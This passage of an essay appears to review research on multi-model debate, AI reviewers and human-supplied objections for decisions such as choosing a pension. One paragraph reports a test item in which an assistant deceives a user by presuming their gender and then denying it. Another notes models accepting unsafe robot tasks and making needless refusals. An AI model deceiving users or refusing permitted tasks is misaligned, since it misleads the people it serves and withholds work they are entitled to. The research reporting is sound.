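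Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues draw a different lesson, that a mixed group does fairly well without anyone having to know in advance which model is best. The best model changed from task to task. Gemini led on jars and football but was among the less accurate models at judging papers. The advantage of a mixed group matters for a service whose users ask about both pensions and surgery. A developer who covers only pensions can find the best model by testing, and has less need for a mixed group.

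Earlier studies of mixed groups disagree, partly because they use different baselines. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran four debate methods on nine benchmarks, randomly choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write each turn. Every method scored 2.7% to 8.2% higher than its average with the two models used separately. *PACE* (2026) compares the same results with the better of the two models. Against that baseline, three methods still gained 0.3 to 2.4 points, but the fourth lost 1.7.

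In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that debate often made groups less accurate. They tested seven mixed groups, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, on three benchmarks. Five of the groups included GPT-4o-mini. Majority accuracy fell after debate in 15 of the 21 cases, as agents switched from right answers to wrong ones. But it also fell in six of nine cases where all the agents were copies of one model, so mixing models can't be the whole cause. Accuracy falls because agents concede, and the rule against conceding prevents that.

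*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that mixed pairs of small models did worse than the better model's uniform team in six of eight comparisons. But when Llama and Ministral debated difficult arithmetic problems together, they scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral alone. Neither model's team came close to the pair's score, so the gain is hard to explain as the weaker model borrowing the stronger one's ability. This is a single result from small models, but it gives developers a reason to test a mixed pair before ruling it out.

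### Reviewing a text for planted errors

A review is closer to a fixed-side debate than a consensus panel is, because the reviewers don't have to agree and the reader can use everything they find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 texts in Korean, which came from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the study's logs. Ten were code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained one planted error of each of five types, including a false fact, an internal contradiction and an omission.

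Claude reviewed the texts in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models also reviewed them. In the main comparison, each reviewer saw only the text and listed problems, which a program matched to the planted errors.

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

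The comparison with two reviews by GPT-5.4 is less favorable to the mixed pair. One of those reviews had failed, which left 29 texts with 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 of these and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has an interval of −2.1 to 10.3, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also found 40% of the errors in an average review, compared with 27% for Claude. Most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from including a stronger reviewer.

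The models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed 65, while two independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The resulting error correlation is 0.31, within the range other studies found between model families. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

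Song excluded 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 sessions in which Claude had reviewed its work in the original conversation. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The comparison between 56.7% and 42.7% didn't include this run, but the remaining Claude reviews are also transcriptions without the original output, and Song describes them as unverified.

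The 14-point difference may be too large for two further reasons. The matching program relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of the errors Claude found in its first run, when it wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English. The same-model pair's result also depended heavily on which reviews were included, because Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the available combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

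Song also reanalyzed an older public dataset of AI error detection and found almost no difference between mixed and same-model pairs (0.5 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.2). Its models date from early 2024 or before and only judged whether a response contained an error.

For someone worried about the spouse, the results by type of error matter more than the totals. In an average review, Claude caught 48% of the false facts and GPT-5.4 caught 58%. They caught only 19% and 21% of the missing content, and both Google models did slightly worse. The other providers' models also saw the original request in this comparison, which should have made omissions easier to notice. The missing content was often a function in a program rather than a consideration in an argument. Still, reviewers from every provider missed most omissions, and switching to a stronger reviewer hardly helped.

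A smaller test in the same study compared changing the model with changing its instructions. Three models from different families audited two software libraries for security problems, each from the point of view of an attacker, a defender and a designer. On average, two lists overlapped by 23% when the same model wrote them from different points of view, and by 15% when different models wrote them from the same point of view. Both changes produced quite different lists, but changing the model made somewhat more difference. Nobody checked whether the reported problems were real, and lists of false alarms would also have low overlap.

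### Products that combine providers

Commercial services already use a second model as a reviewer or as a parallel source. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes two additions to Researcher, a tool that writes research reports for business users. With Critique, one model searches and writes a draft, and a second checks the draft's sources, evidence and completeness before producing the final version. With Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a full report on the same question. A third model then summarizes where the reports agree, where they differ and what is unique to each.

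Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks, each with its own grading criteria. Critique scored 3.3 points higher than single-model Researcher for breadth and depth of analysis, and 2.6 points higher for factual accuracy. The breadth score is the closest thing to a coverage figure on any of these products' pages, but it doesn't show what share of the expected considerations the reports included. The grader was also an OpenAI model. Microsoft didn't test Critique with another copy of the drafting model as the reviewer, so much of the gain might have come from adding any second pass.

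The post includes no test results for Council. According to Microsoft's support page, users must belong to the company's Frontier early-access program, and their administrator must allow Anthropic's models.

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a similar feature called Model Council. In the help article *What is Model Council?*, Castellano writes that three models answer at the same time, and another combines their answers into one that shows where they agree and differ. Castellano says this "helps surface blind spots that any single model might have" but gives no measurements.

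That claim is plausible for a blind spot that only one model has, but it doesn't extend to considerations that all three leave out. The summary could make users less likely to suspect those omissions. If three models discuss growth, inflation and longevity, a user may take their agreement as a sign that nothing else matters. Microsoft's design does keep both full reports, so users can still find points there that the summary drops. Neither product assigns opposite sides, so users also miss the scrutiny of an opponent with a reason to object.

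### Choosing a second model

General rankings are a poor basis for choosing a second model, because the best model changes with the task and two top models may have similar gaps. Nilayam and colleagues note that estimating a model's advantage for a new use requires a labeled test matched to it. For a pension service, that means a set of typical user questions, each with a human-written reference list.

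The developer can ask each candidate the same neutral question twice and calculate the joint miss rate for any two answers, whether they come from the same model or different ones. Suppose the service uses model A and is considering B and C. B is stronger than A, while C is slightly weaker but comes from a provider with different training methods. The table gives invented results for ten questions with 20 considerations each.

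| Two answers from | Each misses | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 30%, 30% | 0.72 | 24% |
| B and B | 20%, 20% | 0.80 | 17% |
| C and C | 33%, 33% | 0.73 | 27% |
| A and B | 30%, 20% | 0.50 | 15% |
| A and C | 30%, 33% | 0.35 | 17% |
| B and C | 20%, 33% | 0.35 | 13% |

Replacing one copy of A with B reduces the joint miss rate from 24% to 15%. Most of that improvement comes from B's greater ability, since two copies of B reach 17%. Mixing the models lowers the rate by only two more points, or four considerations out of 200, which is too few to justify a second contract without more testing.

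C is a better example of a usefully different model. It misses more than A does, but A and C together miss less than two copies of either. They also do about as well as two copies of B, which could matter if B is expensive. A developer who tested candidates only alongside the current model would not have found the best pair, B and C.

A difference in ability causes a second problem in debates that it doesn't cause in reviews. If B argues for the annuity and C for the lump sum, the user may choose the annuity because B argues better. In a consensus panel, the weaker agent can adopt the stronger one's answer, but in a debate C has to keep arguing for the lump sum even when its case is weaker. The developer should therefore run every mixed debate twice, with the models swapping sides, and check whether the same model tends to win on either side.

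If one model does keep winning, B can argue both sides while C takes a neutral role, such as writing the list of considerations that both advocates receive before the debate. This keeps the advocates evenly matched, and C doesn't argue for either side. C could also review the finished transcript, but the reviewers' poor record of spotting missing content suggests that C should write its list before it sees the debate.

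## What human-supplied objections add

People could also write the list of considerations that a neutral model writes before the debate. The retiree's spouse, or a widow whose husband chose a plain annuity, would almost certainly ask what the survivor will live on. There are fairly good reasons to expect people to notice things that models miss. But people seem to catch fewer of a model's errors after seeing its suggestions, so it matters whether the developer asks them before or after.

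### How people's errors differ from models' errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions asked whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether statements about a country's customs were true. Three people answered each question alone, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered each question five times, and again the most common answer counted.

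Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often got different questions wrong. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. The table covers the 3,163 questions the researchers set aside for testing. Its third column shows the accuracy of someone who always knew which of two sources to trust.

| Pair | Error correlation | At least one right | Both wrong |
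|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet and Gemini | 0.60 | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| People and Gemini | 0.41 | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| People and Sonnet | 0.41 | 79.1% | 20.9% |

People and Gemini were about equally accurate on these questions (64.6% and 64.9%), so greater ability can't explain why people made the better partner for Sonnet. People and Sonnet also made different kinds of errors. Among robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. On the safe tasks, Sonnet corrected 15 needless refusals by people, and people corrected one by Sonnet.

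A single objector would probably add less, since each human answer combined input from three people. The researchers also chose only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left many errors for people to correct. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had found less room for improvement in an earlier set of 1,886 questions. GPT-5-mini beat people on that set by about 19 points on average, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. People can add less when the model is better, at least on questions with a known answer.

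### What happens when people see the AI's answer first

Shi and colleagues showed one assisted group Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. For the other assisted group, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers.

On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% of the time when they saw its suggestions. On the questions Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2% of the time alone and 21.8% of the time with its help. The models' suggestions helped people on the questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's). Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people corrected far fewer of the models' errors.

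In one conversation, an assistant told a user that eating disorders were "statistically less likely" for their demographic, which presumed the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone recognized the deception, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions judged the message honest, even though the correct reading was among them. Across the deception questions, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time.

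The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, other studies are consistent with the drop. Xu and colleagues found that, on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, its correct suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis after a wrong AI suggestion, although every specialist benefited overall.

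### Why combining answers gained so little

A program could also collect both answers and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 configurations, using rules that mostly compared how confident the people and the model were. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each configuration afterwards, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The gain in Xu and colleagues' study was 0.4 points.

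Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, had more success with mixed crowds of people and models, but only under certain conditions. They compared people with 18 models at judging whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered to swap one group for another, such as men for women. They measured overlap in errors with Q, a statistic that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for the greatest possible overlap. Q is usually higher than the error correlation r for the same answers. It averaged 0.387 among people, 0.855 among models and 0.548 in mixed groups. The table shows accuracy for groups of eight.

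| Group | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Strongest models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and strongest models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

With simple averaging, adding people helped only alongside the strongest models. The learned weights worked much better because they gave more influence to whichever person or model was reliable on a given topic. But learning them requires many past questions with known answers, and few pension decisions have a known answer.

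These difficulties matter less for a debate than for a program that must output one answer. The program has to decide whom to trust, but a debate can show the user both the advocates' points and the person's. Coverage therefore works more like the perfect chooser's score, because a point counts if anyone raises it. The user still has to recognize which points matter, and may defer to a fluent model as the raters did.

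### Evidence from diagnosis and review

Naming a diagnosis without being given options is closer to thinking of a consideration than choosing from a list is. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 written cases, using 40,762 responses from physicians. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Depending on the model, its list omitted the correct one in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician named the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time.

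The figures imply that the best model and one physician both missed the correct diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 34% for the model alone. Physicians missed 49% of the diagnoses on their own, so the joint rate would have been 17% if the misses were independent. The implied error correlation is about 0.3. With a group of five physicians instead of one, the joint rate was about 15%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would leave fewer diagnoses for physicians to add. An editorial board also chose the cases partly for their teaching value.

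Reviews of written work give more direct evidence about omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. In these reviews, 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments were about missing content. Three AI reviewers together reproduced only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that people raised about nine concerns per scientific paper, about matters such as scope and motivation, that no AI system flagged. These concerns resemble framing gaps because they question the whole project.

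One person may raise fewer of the relevant points than a model does. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model's reviews of machine-learning papers covered 52% of the concerns pooled from human reviewers, while another human reviewer covered 27%. But the model's reviews were much longer, with a median of 36 concerns compared with 11, and the two covered about the same share once the researchers controlled for length. People are useful mainly because they differ from the models and from one another. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 review points and found far more overlap among AI reviewers than among human ones, though the AI reviewers also made valid criticisms that people had missed.

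The gap between 6.9% and 52% probably reflects how much of the relevant knowledge is public. Thousands of published reviews show what a good paper needs, but a team may never have written down what its coding agent tends to get wrong. A model can learn the general case for an annuity from public text, but only the couple knows that one of them has no income.

### When people make the same mistakes

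*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and GPT-5 models were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments.

They also worked out when a person who doesn't know how good a model is can be certain of benefiting from it. Let H be the person's estimate, A the model's and θ the truth. Let δ be the lowest covariance between A and θ that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the two sources' errors. In their basic model, where errors follow a normal distribution, giving A some positive weight is guaranteed to help only if

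γ < δ · Var(H | θ) / Var(H).

The fraction on the right is the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise. The more accurate the person is, the less shared error they can tolerate. The same algebra applies with the roles reversed, when a user relies on the debate and doesn't know how good the objector is.

A benefit is easiest to guarantee when the correlation is negative, but this occurred in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation for the experiments to −0.338. The same instruction lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.498.

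The ForecastBench figure is weak evidence about other tasks, partly because some correlation between forecasting errors is unavoidable. The forecasts were also unusually poor, with average squared errors of about 0.5 for both people and models, while answering 50% every time would normally score 0.25. The correlation of 0.216 is closer to the value of about 0.3 implied by the physicians' results.

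People can also share a model's habits of thought. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 social scientists and 25 models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussing racial or gender inequality. The share of female authors was among the strongest predictors for racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it. Only six picked the share of Asian authors for gender inequality. Both people and models tended to look for race when the question was about race.

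### What one person adds to the pension debate

Suppose each advocate misses 30% of the considerations on the reference list, and their error correlation is 0.36. Both would then miss 16.6% of the list. A person who knows less than either advocate, and misses half the list independently of them, would still halve these shared omissions to 8.3% by contributing objections.

To see what correlation does to this result, treat the two advocates as one source that misses a consideration only when both do. The formula for two sources then gives

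share that all three miss = 0.166 × 0.5 + r · √(0.166 × 0.834 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.083 + 0.186r,

where r is the correlation between the person's misses and the advocates' joint misses.

| Correlation r | All three miss | Share of the advocates' omissions that the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10.2% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 12.0% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 16% |
| 0.41 | 15.9% | 4% |

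Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and a single model on fixed questions. At that level, the person adds almost nothing. None of these studies measured r for omissions in a debate. The physicians are a more relevant comparison, since they missed about half of all diagnoses and about 70% of those the best model missed. A person with that record would reduce the 16.6% to 11.6%, and a group like the five physicians would reduce it to about 7.5%.

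The correlation can also be negative if the developer chooses the right person. A widow might miss half the list because she has little to say about fees or investment growth, but if she supplies 80% of what the advocates omit, only 3.3% of the list is still missing. The developer's choice of person can therefore matter more than how much that person knows overall.

### Whom to ask

Public comments on proposed US regulations show why one kind of contributor isn't enough. In the comments that *DOCKET* (2026) analyzes, industry groups wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and labor unions about safety, and no single group raised all the concerns. Models asked to write such comments didn't reproduce this mix. Only 0.8% of their claims came from personal experience, and about 60% were procedural, compared with 16% of people's.

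In the pension debate, the people affected include the spouse, other retirees and survivors of retirees who chose each option. Practitioners, such as a pension counsellor and a scheme administrator, know which mistakes recur and which deadlines people miss. Critics reject the usual advice. One might think that insurers oversell annuities, and another that most people should delay retirement instead of choosing either option now.

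The user should contribute too, because they may be the only one who knows about an illness, a debt or a child who needs support. It may be enough to ask them "Who else depends on this money?" and "What are you most worried about?" before the debate.

### How to ask

The developer should collect objections before anyone reads the advocates' speeches. Contributors should write separately, as with the reference list, and work from a short description of the couple's circumstances with names removed. A useful prompt is "What would you want to know before deciding?" People with direct experience can also say what they regret or what surprised them.

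After submitting their lists, contributors can read the debate and add anything it brings to mind. The software should store these additions separately and leave the original lists unchanged. In Li and colleagues' theory-building study, the scientists' explanations became about 12% less varied after they saw the statistical results. Some of that drop was a sensible response to evidence, but a persuasive AI speech could narrow people's thinking without providing any evidence.

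A user can't wait a week for ten strangers to write objections. A service can collect objections in advance for common situations, such as a married retiree choosing between a lump sum and an annuity, and ask only the user and perhaps the spouse at the time of the debate. The people who write these objections shouldn't also write the reference list used to test the debate, because the model would then score well merely by repeating the objections it was given.

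### How to merge duplicates

If ten contributors each make 11 points, the developer starts with 110 objections, many of them repeated. Zöller and colleagues had the same problem with 63,732 differently worded diagnoses, which they reduced to 18,130 concepts by matching them to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that lists synonyms. Considerations about a couple's retirement have no comparable vocabulary, so a developer may use software that groups texts by similarity.

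Such software can discard the points that the developer most needs. When Li and colleagues grouped explanations this way, the program placed only 9.6% to 31.5% of the scientists' explanations in clusters, compared with 92% to 100% of the models', and labeled the rest as noise. Voting carries a similar risk. The groups of five physicians could list only their five highest-ranked diagnoses, so a correct diagnosis suggested by one member could be left off the list.

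A safer rule is to merge two objections only if the same reply would fully answer both. "What will my wife live on?" and "My husband's annuity stopped when he died" can share a reply about survivor benefits, but "A joint annuity pays much less if your wife is 15 years younger" needs a different one. A model can suggest merges, but a person should approve them, and the software should keep the original wording of every objection.

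An objection that only one person raised deserves a check for truth and relevance before anyone drops it. Its writing quality is a poor guide. Raters in the theory-building study preferred the models' theories without knowing who had written them, and they rated more elaborate theories higher even though elaboration didn't make the predictions more accurate. Readers could likewise favor polished text over a blunt sentence from a widow.

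### How to get an answer from both advocates

Both advocates should write their openings before they see the objections, so that the developer can tell which objections they would have missed. The software then gives each objection to both advocates and requires a direct reply from each. Each reply should state whether the objection is true, whether it applies to this couple, and how it changes the choice. An advocate may also name the fact it would need to answer. If a reply is missing, the user should see "not answered" in its place.

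Both advocates need to reply to human-supplied objections because some, such as the possibility of mixing the two options, weaken both sides' cases. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) also reports that AI agents in a discussion rarely challenge one another's basic framing, so the developer can't rely on one advocate to press the other for an answer. *DOCKET* notes that US law similarly requires agencies to answer significant public comments.

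An advocate can still technically follow its instructions while avoiding the objection. In *Argument Collapse*, models followed a concession with a proposal about twice as often as human writers did (28.5% compared with 14.6%). The annuity advocate might write, "Survivor income is a valid concern, so consider life insurance," without saying what the spouse would receive under a plain annuity. The instructions should require it to say this before it suggests a remedy.

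### Showing the user the original words

The user should read each objection in its original wording, above the two replies, with a label such as "widow of a retiree" or "pension counsellor". If the widow writes, "His pension stopped the week he died and I had to sell the house," a model might restate this as "Survivors may experience reduced income," which is accurate but leaves out how serious the loss was.

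Summaries also tend to underrepresent uncommon views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and had several models summarize them. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order in which a model receives opinions also affects its summary.

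Rewriting objections can also help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) proposes using models to turn personal stories into structured arguments, so that people who struggle with official language are heard. If an objection needs rewriting, its author should approve the new version, and the user should see both the original and the rewrite.

Showing the author's own words may also prompt readers to think more, since sincere dissent stimulated more thought than assigned dissent in the devil's-advocate experiments. It is not clear whether an objection on a screen has the same effect.

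### Archives and checklists

Using existing material is much cheaper than recruiting people. Regulators publish comments on proposed pension rules, ombudsmen publish decisions on complaints, and retirees discuss their choices in online forums. People wrote most of this without seeing the advocates' case. A developer should search this material by the couple's circumstances, such as "widow" or "spouse without a pension", rather than by the user's question.

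Professional checklists require even less work. A counsellor's intake form will probably ask about marriage, health, debts and dependents before it asks about products. The software can ask every user the same questions, and a single question about the spouse's income would close the gap in every pension debate the service runs.

The models may have trained on much of this public material, so an archive will probably help more with objections they learned but fail to produce than with objections they never learned. Archives also overrepresent people with complaints, and recent entries may be AI-written. Older entries are mostly free of AI writing but may describe rules that no longer apply, so every entry needs a date.

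An archive can't help with last month's change to the scheme's rules, because nobody has experienced its effects yet, so the scheme's administrator is the person to ask. For very personal questions, such as those about an estranged child or a terminal illness, even a description without names may identify the user. In those cases, the service should rely on a checklist and the user's own answers, and contact the spouse only with the user's permission.

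### Bad objections, overload and cost

Some objectors will be wrong. A retiree might insist, for example, that taking the lump sum always cancels the spouse's state pension. Two copies of one model could both accept this, so a practitioner should check factual claims before adding them to the debate. The practitioner should also check whether personal experiences are relevant, because a true story about one pension scheme may not apply to another.

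Some contributors will have an interest in the outcome. An insurance agent may earn commission on annuities, and adult children may hope to inherit what remains of a lump sum. Their objections can still be sound. The service should state the interest next to the objection and look for contributors with opposing interests.

Too many objections can bury the important ones. If 40 objections each receive two 80-word replies, the user has 6,400 words of replies to read. The service could show five objections in full and list the others by title. The user or a counsellor should choose the five by importance, since each advocate would favour the ones that suit its side. At least one of the five should be an objection that only one person raised.

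Recruiting people for every conversation would be expensive. Shi and colleagues advertised $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, ten lay contributors would cost $150 before fees, and a counsellor would charge far more. Reusing the objections for 1,000 users in similar circumstances would reduce the lay contributors' cost to 15 cents per user, but the service would need to pay again whenever the rules change.
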